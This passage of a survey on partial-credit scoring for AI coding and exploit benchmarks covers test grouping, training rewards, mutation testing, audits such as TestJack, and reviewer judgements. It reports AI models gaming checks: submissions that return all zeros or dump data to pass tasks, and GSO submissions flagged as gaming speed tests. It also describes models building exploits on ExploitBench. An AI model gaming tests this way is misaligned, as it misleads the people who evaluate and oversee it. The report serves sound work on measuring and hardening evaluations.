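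Verhoeff (2006), in *The IOI is (not) a Science Olympiad*, reports even more doubtful credit on two other tasks. Wouter van Leeuwen, a master's student, read the submitted programs, ran new tests and gave zero to every incorrect program. This removed over 30% of all the points that contestants had earned on one task and over 50% on the other. On the second task, the official tests had missed 57 incorrect programs. They had also given 60 points to some good programs that deserved 100, because the largest inputs were slightly too big for one combination of programming language and method. Both percentages include more than superficial credit, since a program with a single slip also dropped to zero.

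### From single tests to groups and subtasks

The Polish Olympiad in Informatics used a stricter rule. It divided the test inputs into sets, and a program earned a set's points only by solving every input in it. Forišek explains that organisers can then bundle large random inputs with small tricky ones that defeat most shortcuts. The IOI adopted the idea in 2005, when Poland hosted the contest. Verhoeff gives the general rule, which also works when single tests can earn partial marks:

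group score = lowest score of any test in the group

Grouping tests was meant to stop contestants from collecting points by guessing. If a question has two likely answers, a coin flip earns half marks on average when every test counts separately. It earns a quarter of the marks when tests are in groups of two, which were common in 2005, and about a thousandth in groups of ten. However, Forišek notes that a program with a minor bug can lose even more points than before. In the worked example, the sound method's score drops from 0.30 to 0.

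Forišek proposed another scheme that treats wrong answers and slow programs differently. Each task would have ten small inputs that every program must solve, and at least 20 further inputs that determine the score. A program could crash or run out of time on a large input and still score points, but any wrong answer would leave it with none. This would reject the memoriser and keep some credit for the brute-force program, which is only slow. It would still give nothing to the sound method with a slip, because the slip produces wrong answers.

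IOI 2010's *Competition rules* gave the groups a clearer purpose by dividing every task into subtasks, which are easier versions of the problem with, for example, looser time limits or simplifying assumptions. Most subtasks had a fixed score that a program earned only by passing all of the subtask's tests. If the easy tests in the worked example cover a version with small inputs, the brute-force program has solved that version completely, and its score of 0.5 fairly describes what it can do.

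IOI 2026's *contest rules* still use the lowest score within each subtask, but then take the contestant's best result for that subtask across all submissions. *RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the same protocol when testing a language model on the 2024 problems, with 50 submissions for each. More submissions allow more guesses. A guessing program with a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing a subtask has about a 5% chance of passing at least once in 50 independent tries. The final score can also combine subtasks that different programs solved, even if no single program solves them all.

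### The same rules as training rewards

A rule that works well for reporting results can be a poor training reward, because a model learns from how its attempts compare with one another. Suppose its attempts at a problem are the four failed programs from the worked example. The group-average method described earlier gives them these advantages:

| Rule | Stub | Memoriser | Brute force | Sound method, one slip |
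|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, floor-corrected or weighted rate | −1.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Squared pass rate | −1.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| Grouped score | −0.6 | −0.6 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Full pass only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Floor correction has no effect here, because the group-average method cancels any shift or change of scale that applies to every score. The weights have no effect either, because none of the four programs passes a hard test. Grouping gives less credit than any other rule except the full-pass-only rule, but it pushes the model hardest towards brute force, which is the only program it rewards.

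### Counting tests up to the first failure

Fu and colleagues trained small models to solve contest problems and to keep revising their programs even after these had passed the visible tests. They wanted to give partial credit on difficult problems without encouraging models to settle for the first few tests. If a suite has N tests and a program passes k of them before its first failure, the reward is

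reward = (k / N)²

A program that first fails on test 31 of 100 scores 0.3² = 0.09, even if it passes every later test, and a program that fails only the first test scores 0.

The reward therefore depends on the order of the tests. The brute-force program in the worked example gets 0.64 if the easiest tests come first, but 0 if even one hard test comes before them. If the tests are shuffled, a program that passes p tests and fails f passes an average of p / (f + 1) before its first failure. For the brute-force program that is 80 / 21, or about four tests, and its average reward is 0.003, so shuffling makes the rule almost the same as rewarding only full passes.

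Fu and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen3-4B-2507, a small open model. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved in a single attempt on two sets from LiveCodeBench:

| Training reward | 167 problems | 175 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Full passes only | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| k / N | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| (k / N)² | 70.40 | 61.57 |

Both kinds of partial credit did clearly better than credit for full passes only. Squaring added about two more points, which is only three or four problems in each set. The experiment doesn't include the ordinary pass rate, so we can't tell whether stopping at the first failure helped.

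These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that partial credit gave no lasting benefit. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues sampled 8 attempts per problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 34% chance of at least one full pass in 8 attempts and a 56% chance in 16. With fewer attempts, a full-pass reward more often provides no signal, so partial credit can help more. This explanation is a guess, because the models and problems also differed.

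### Discounting easy and numerous tests

Wang and colleagues, who measured how heavily easy tests dominate many suites, developed a training method called VeRPO to correct for this. Let ρⱼ be the share of the model's attempts that pass test j, and let nⱼ be roughly the number of tests with a similar share. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

weight of test j = e^(−2ρⱼ) / nⱼ

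An attempt's reward is the total weight of the tests it passes. Each test's weight is a fraction whose numerator is 0.67 if 20% of attempts pass the test and 0.15 if 95% do. The denominator divides that value among similar tests, so 100 equally easy tests together count only as much as one would alone.

This second step, dividing by the number of similar tests, can reverse the ranking of two programs. In the earlier example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones, weighting for difficulty alone gives 13.5 to the program that passes 90 easy tests and 10.85 to the one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones. After the division, their scores are 0.14 and 0.41.

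Using the full weights can also turn a penalty into a reward. Suppose a suite has 100 easy tests and one hard one, and a program passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one. With difficulty weights alone, it scores 14.17, just below the group's average of 14.38, because a typical attempt passes 95 easy tests, so training would discourage it. With the full weights, it scores 0.81, well above the average of 0.28.

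In the worked example, the five programs pass an average of 60% of the easy tests. If every easy test has that pass rate, VeRPO's weights lower the brute-force program's score from 0.80 to 0.39 of full marks and the sound method's from 0.30 to 0.17. The gap between them shrinks by more than half, but the brute-force program still scores higher.

Large weights for rarely passed tests also make faulty tests more harmful. For example, the LiveCodeBench test that accepts only one of many valid answers would give a large reward to the few attempts that hardcode that answer. The weights also change with the model, so an evaluator who wants to use them on a leaderboard would have to fix them in advance, for example from the results of several older models.

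### What VeRPO's gain consists of

VeRPO combines the weighted tests with a separate reward for full passes, which is slightly smaller when the model needs more attempts. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 percentage points. The largest gain was in the Codeforces comparison described earlier, where Qwen3-8B solved 40.44% of the problems with VeRPO, up from 31.61% with ordinary training on full passes.

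Partial credit doesn't account for all of this. The table shows what happened on the same problems when the researchers changed the partial credit or left out the full-pass reward:

| Partial credit | Alone | With VeRPO's full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68 |
| Plain pass rate | 29.41 | 35.75 |
| Weighted for difficulty only | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| Weighted for difficulty and number | 37.62 | 40.44 |

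VeRPO reached 34.68% without any partial credit, so the weighted tests added 5.76 of the 8.83 points. The rest presumably came from its other changes, such as the preference for solutions that need fewer attempts. Adding the plain pass rate or the difficulty weights to the full-pass reward gained about a point or less, and only the version that also discounted numerous tests made a large difference.

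The 8.83-point gain is also the best of many results. Across all six benchmarks, the average gain over ordinary full-pass training was 3.12 points with revisions and 1.26 with a single attempt. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gain was 2.86 points on Codeforces but 6.29 on LiveCodeBench.

VeRPO makes more of the training data useful. When only full passes were rewarded, 60% to 70% of groups had the same reward for every attempt at the problem, so the model learned nothing from them. With VeRPO, this was true of fewer than 25% of groups for most of training. But rewarding the plain pass rate also provides more signal than rewarding only full passes, and on its own it gave the worst result in the table.

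### Why another weighted reward did not help

For the weighted reward mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues ran three models on each problem before training and labelled its tests easy, medium or hard according to how often the models passed them. On their 403 test problems, the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were:

| Training reward | Solved with one attempt | Solved in any of 16 attempts |
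|---|---|---|
| Full passes only | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Plain pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Weighted for difficulty | 40.4% | 55.3% |
| Pass rate for 256 steps, then full passes for 512 | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The two-stage reward was meant to use partial credit while full passes were rare, then remove the bias from partial credit. In the end, it performed the same as rewarding only full passes. The weighted reward did no better than the plain pass rate.

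The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Li and colleagues, weighted reward | Wang and colleagues, VeRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty ratings | Three models, before training | The model's own attempts, throughout training |
| Discount for numerous easy tests | No | Yes |
| Separate reward for full passes | No | Yes |
| Attempts per problem in training | 16 | 10 |
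| Revisions | None | None or up to three |

The weighted reward that Li and colleagues tested is closest to the version of VeRPO that weights tests only by difficulty, with no full-pass reward. Wang and colleagues found that this version did better than ordinary full-pass training on two benchmarks and worse on three. The two studies therefore agree more than their main results suggest, since in both, weighting hard tests more heavily wasn't enough to beat full-pass training consistently. Only Wang and colleagues tried combining it with a full-pass reward, which worked.

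The difficulty labels were also rough, because Li and colleagues usually split each suite into thirds by difficulty. A suite with 90 easy tests and 10 hard ones could have 23 easy tests in its hardest third. They describe their weighting as an approximation of a method from Xiaomi, which hasn't published all the details. They also didn't tune the training settings for each reward.

On this evidence, a developer who wants to train on partial credit should give numerous easy tests less weight and keep a separate reward for full passes. The developer should also train a second model on full passes only for comparison, since the benefit of partial credit may be a point or two.

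### Reporting how far an exploit gets

The stages of a capability ladder serve the same purpose as the groups, and averaging all the flags has the same problems as the pass rate. Suppose two models attack ten flaws on Lee and Brumley's 16-flag ladder. Model A triggers all ten flaws but gets no further. Model B uses two of them to take full control but only reaches the faulty code in the other eight.

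| | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Engine primitives | General primitives | Control | Average of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Model B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30% |

The averages are nearly equal, and the model that can't exploit anything has the slightly higher one. The counts for each stage show the difference between the models. They also give early warning, which a pass/fail score would not.

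A shorter report could give the highest stage that the model proved on each flaw. Model A triggered ten flaws, while Model B gained control through two and only reached the code in the other eight. But the evaluator shouldn't number the stages from 1 to 5 and average them, because an average treats each step as equally important. Model A would then outscore Model B, 2.0 to 1.8.

A grader should count the highest stage reached even if a lower one is missing. If it counted stages only up to the first gap, the way RefineRL's reward counts tests, it would have given no credit for the engine primitives that Mythos Preview built on one flaw before setting the crash flag.

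The evaluator also has to decide when a stage counts as proven. Lee and Brumley generally require only one of the stage's flags, so a model that locates one memory region can be credited with general primitives before it can read or write there. Requiring every flag in the stage would prevent this, and requiring them all from one submission would show that the abilities work together. As with grouped tests, the stricter rule hides the progress of a model that is missing only one flag.

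The highest stage reached across the whole benchmark needs more caution, because it rises with the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of gaining control in each attempt has a 71% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts at each of 41 flaws. That success is real and may be exactly what a safety team needs to know about, but the report should include the number of attempts.

Separate stages also let the team respond differently to each one. For example, the team might test a model more often once the model builds any engine primitive, and restrict access once the model can run its own code.

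## Checking whether a partial-credit score tracks progress

A scoring rule can reweight test results, but it can't add information missing from them. Before relying on a partial-credit score, an evaluator should find out what earns it by grading deliberately bad work, adding tests and having people read submissions. Checking whether the score measures progress is a separate task, which requires following unfinished attempts to see whether those with high scores are more likely to succeed later.

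### Grading work of known quality

The easiest check is to grade submissions whose quality the evaluator already knows. Benchmark developers often skip even the simplest of these, an empty submission. Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine reported no result for a trivial agent. The exception, GAIA, reported how well a search engine did.

Doing nothing is only one way for an agent to be worthless and still pass tasks. On tau-bench, an agent that answers every request by printing all the data passes 40% of the airline tasks, slightly more than the do-nothing agent.

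*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passes a task in KernelBench, the graphics-chip benchmark, by returning nothing but zeros. The task is to turn 393,216 numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The grader compares the program's output with a reference on random inputs and accepts any error up to 0.01. The average proportion is only about 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros is close enough to pass.

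To check partial credit, the evaluator should also submit unfinished versions of the reference solution. Suppose the reference is a database with ten features, and the evaluator removes eight from one copy and two from another. If the first copy scores 70% and the second 74%, most of the score doesn't depend on how much of the database works. A copy with one small mistake should score well, because it is a genuine near-miss.

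Scoring a correct solution written in a different way checks for the opposite error, where the tests reject good work. Such a solution should get full marks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing does this systematically. The evaluator makes many copies of a correct program, inserts one small fault into each, and counts how many of the faulty copies fail at least one test:

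mutation score = faults caught / faults inserted

Here is a correct version of the February function:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0):
        return 29
    return 28
```

Suppose the suite tests only 2023 and 2024, and the evaluator inserts four faults:

| Inserted fault | Caught by 2023 or 2024? | Year that catches it |
|---|---|---|
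| `year % 4` becomes `year % 5` | Yes | 2024 |
| The last line returns 27 | Yes | 2023 |
| `year % 100` becomes `year % 200` | No | 1900 |
| `year % 400` becomes `year % 800` | No | 2000 |

The suite catches two of the four faults, so its mutation score is 50%. Adding a test for the year 1900 raises the score to 75%, and adding one for 2000 as well raises it to 100%. Adding tests for a hundred non-century years instead would leave the score at 50%.

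A score that counts the faults a test suite catches needs two precautions. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which measures how well coding agents write tests, ignores any test that fails on the correct program, since a test that rejects everything would otherwise get credit for catching every fault. The evaluator also has to exclude code changes that don't affect the program's behavior. For example, replacing `year % 4 == 0` with `year % 4 < 1` gives the same answer for every year, so no test could catch it.

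Du and colleagues used this method to measure KernelBench's grader. They inserted 10,303 faults into working solutions to 188 problems and found a valid input that exposed 7,384 of them. The official check, which uses five random inputs, missed 1,248 of these (16.9%). It missed some kinds of fault much more often than others:

| Kind of fault | Faults that a valid input exposes | Missed by the official check |
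|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as adding instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Boundaries, such as skipping leftover items | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Coordination between parallel threads | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as storing totals with too few digits | 271 | 78.6% |

More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't help much. For example, the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench's official inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a program that omits ReLU gives the same results as one that includes it. The grader needs both positive and negative inputs, because a program that always returns zero would pass if all the inputs were negative.

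Choosing inputs deliberately works much better. Du and colleagues caught 98.0% of the faults with two inputs per problem, selected to expose as many faults as possible. When they selected the inputs using only half of the faults, they still caught 94.8% of the other half.

The 16.9% is not the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because that share depends on how often models make each kind of mistake, and the inserted faults may not resemble the mistakes models make. A test suite could catch every small fault inserted into the reference and still accept a program that uses a different, wrong method. To find out how much a published score is inflated, the evaluator has to retest real submissions.

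### Re-testing old submissions

Zhu and colleagues used this method to find the 31-point overstatement for KernelBench mentioned earlier. They gave another model, o3-mini, three model-written programs for each task in the benchmark's first level and asked it to look for flaws and write a test for each one it found. They then checked the tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of model-written programs.

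Some of the official inputs were hardly any use for telling correct programs from incorrect ones. One task subtracts 2 from each number and then applies ReLU, so any input between 0 and 1 gives zero. Another averages a set of proportions that always add up to 1, so the answer depends only on how many there are. The official tests also never changed the size of the input. One accepted program read memory it had never filled whenever it had more threads than items to process. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists five benchmarks and systems for this kind of code, none of which varies the size or number format of the inputs when checking correctness.

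Stricter tests can also fail programs for not doing things they may never have been meant to do. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 838 published programs for graphics chips, of which 548 passed a test with five random inputs. On a fuller set of tests, 136 of the 548 (25%) failed with ordinary numbers, and another 362 failed only with lower-precision number formats. Most of those 362 rejected the format, which their publishers had never clearly promised to support. Counting all 362 as errors would raise the failure rate from 25% to 91%, so the estimate depends mainly on what the programs were supposed to do.

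Harsh test inputs can make correct programs fail. Two correct programs may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different rounding errors, which grow when the numbers are large. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method for generating test inputs and found that it rejected correct programs 107 times.

### TestJack

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, tried to avoid unfair tests by using the written task to decide what to test and the reference solution to check the answers. For each submission that passes a benchmark, TestJack works as follows:

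1. An AI agent sets up three copies of the software: one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one unchanged, which reveals any tests that pass without a solution.
2. The agent turns the task description into a list of requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover.
3. It looks for code that no test runs, stored answers and ordinary mistakes, then writes a test for each suspected fault. The reference must pass the test and the submission must fail it.
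4. A second agent decides whether the task description really requires what the test checks. If it does, TestJack rejects the submission.

Yao and colleagues audited five benchmarks, using results from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Rejected by TestJack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
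| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

DeepSWE accounts for four-fifths of the rejections, so the overall figure mostly reflects that one benchmark. Its developers wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests borrowed from existing projects, but DeepSWE still did far worse than SWE-bench Verified. TestJack examined only passing submissions, so its corrections could only lower the success rates.

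The weakest step is the second agent's decision about what the task requires. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the audit, which examined a few submissions per task and ran the resulting tests on all the others without judging each failure again. On three of the benchmarks, it cost 85% less and rejected 72% of the submissions that the full audit rejected. But the full audit had accepted about half of the submissions that the cheaper version rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to vague task descriptions. Reusing a test on other submissions is therefore risky unless the task clearly requires what the test checks.

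The same problem makes published estimates hard to compare. *Probe to Generate* (2026) cites a finding that 29.6% of passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified behave incorrectly, nearly four times TestJack's figure. Different definitions of "incorrect" may explain much of the difference. Yao and colleagues note that an earlier tool, PatchDiff, flagged repairs that behaved differently from the reference, but reviewers could confirm errors in only 28.6% of the flagged repairs they checked.

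Writing extra tests before seeing any submissions catches much less. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses deliberately faulty versions of the reference to strengthen a benchmark's tests. On the same three benchmarks, these tests caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack's full audit had rejected. This comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as correct. But tests written without seeing a submission would plausibly miss mistakes that depend on how that submission works.

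An evaluator auditing partial credit would have to run the new tests on failed submissions too, which TestJack's audit did not do. If the failed submissions rank differently under the new tests, the old scores were a poor guide to which ones were closer to success.

### Asking how much work remains

A person who reads a submission can estimate how long it would take to finish the job, which tests don't measure. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* did this for 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

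METR estimated that the 15 attempts needed an average of 42 more minutes of work, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had taken per task. The four attempts that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes, which implies about 48 for the other 11. Attempts that passed the tests therefore tended to have less work left, although the estimates are rough and four attempts are very few.

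Most of the remaining work was on things the tests did not cover. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one got the main function wrong. Whether these faults matter depends on the purpose of the evaluation. People who have to maintain the code will care about documentation, but a safety team that wants to know whether a model can write a working program may not.

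In METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% rate would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test results. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

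The reviewers also rated each change's progress from 0 to 100%, a form of partial credit based on direct judgement. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, so some of the rejections probably reflected small objections or differences in taste. But METR got a similar result when it counted any change rated above 80% as a success, which suggests that fussy reviewers don't explain the gap.

The study tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. The reviewers also saw few code changes that had failed the tests, so their ratings don't show whether a failed change with a high pass rate is closer to being finished than one with a low pass rate. Another study could find out by having reviewers estimate the remaining work on failed changes without seeing the scores.

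### Using a model as the reader

Reading every submission takes too long for most evaluators, so some have a model do it. GSO, a benchmark in which models have to make existing software run faster, uses GPT-5 to detect submissions that game the benchmark. For each submission, GPT-5 gets the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a description of what counts as gaming. It judges the submission several times, and the majority verdict is used.

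The tests accepted a submission from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that contained a bug. The software selects rows from a table and can use a faster method when the row numbers are consecutive. To save time, the submission checked only the first, middle and last numbers. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, it treats the numbers as consecutive and returns rows 0 to 4.

The detector flagged an average of 30% of attempts as gaming, and 18% of all attempts were flagged but still passed the correctness tests. A full success on GSO also requires at least 95% of the expert's speed-up, and at that standard the rate fell to between 1% and 5%. Gaming was therefore much more common among attempts that a lenient score might reward than among full successes. Removing flagged submissions still changed the rankings considerably, and o3 fell from second place to sixth.

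GSO's developers tuned the detector by checking hundreds of the submissions it had flagged. This can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show how much gaming the detector misses. To estimate that, people also have to read a random sample of the submissions it accepted. They should then test the detector on cases that weren't used to tune it.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen submissions and find that 5 earned their credit superficially, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 21%. Sampling separately from low, medium and high scores also helps, since a score may be reliable in one range and misleading in another.

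### Predicting later success

If partial credit measures progress, attempts with higher scores should succeed more often when given more time. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) provide some of the data needed to test this. They ran two open models on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench and counted how many of the 16 flags each run set. Each run could last up to 2,000 turns, where a turn is one model response.

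Normally a run ends when the model replies without using a tool, often because it thinks it has finished or can't go further. More than nine in ten runs ended this way. In a second set of runs, the software told the model to continue each time, and replaced its history with a summary when the history grew too long:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average flags when the model could stop | 3.07 | 3.02 |
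| Average flags when it had to continue | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Runs that gained flags after first trying to stop | 53 of 116 | 22 of 41 |

Kang and colleagues then improved the method by restarting a model from a summary whenever it kept trying to stop. The summary had to label any claim that a stage was impossible as unproven. They tested this on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had exploited. When DeepSeek and MiMo could stop on their own, neither had used any of these flaws to run its own code. With the new method, DeepSeek did so with two of the flaws and MiMo with five.

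A low score can therefore come before full success, even when the model has concluded that it can't go further. In 61 cases in the runs with ordinary summaries, a model called a stage impossible and later reached it. Progress slowed as runs went on, however. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600.

This is evidence that stopping early makes models look weaker than they are, but it doesn't show that early flags predict code execution. Kang and colleagues don't report whether the runs that eventually succeeded had more flags at the first stop than the runs that failed. That comparison would be rough anyway, with only seven flaws exploited across the two models.

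As with similarity scores, it would also have to compare attempts on the same task. Suppose evaluators continue 100 unfinished runs and get these results:

| | High early score, later succeeded | Low early score, later succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaw | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Hard flaw | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Both | 21 of 50 (42%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

When runs on both flaws are counted together, those with high early scores succeed more than twice as often as those with low scores. But within each flaw, the early score doesn't predict success. The combined difference arises because runs on the easier flaw tend to have higher early scores.

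*Continue or Restart?* (2026) uses 147,002 runs by coding agents to test how well the early part of a run predicts failure, separately across different tasks and among attempts at the same task. It bases its predictions on the record of the run rather than a partial score, so it doesn't directly test whether partial scores track progress.

Two other coding benchmarks offer indirect evidence. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents build on their own earlier code. They passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Passing one step therefore predicts passing the next, but this could be because stronger agents and easier tasks produce more passes throughout. In the other benchmark, model rankings changed with more attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.8% of its runs and Gemini 4 Argon 10.1%, but with four attempts per task, Gemini solved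 27.5% of tasks at least once and Claude 24.6%.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents passed the first stage of a changing software feature in 62.7% of runs but completed the whole feature in 28.5%. Agents that did well on the first stage tended to do well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of this agreement is automatic, because an agent can't complete the whole feature without passing the first stage. The result supports using early stages to rank agents, but not to estimate how often they will complete the whole feature.

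There is very little evidence that partial scores predict later full success. None of these studies checks whether, among failed attempts at the same task, those with higher partial scores were more likely to succeed with more effort. They also don't test whether a higher partial score from one model means that the next model is more likely to solve the task.

Evaluators could start to answer the second question with results they already have. They could take the tasks that an older model failed, subtract each task's floor from its score, and group the tasks by how long a human expert needs. They could then check whether a newer model solved more of the tasks in each group on which the older model had scored high.
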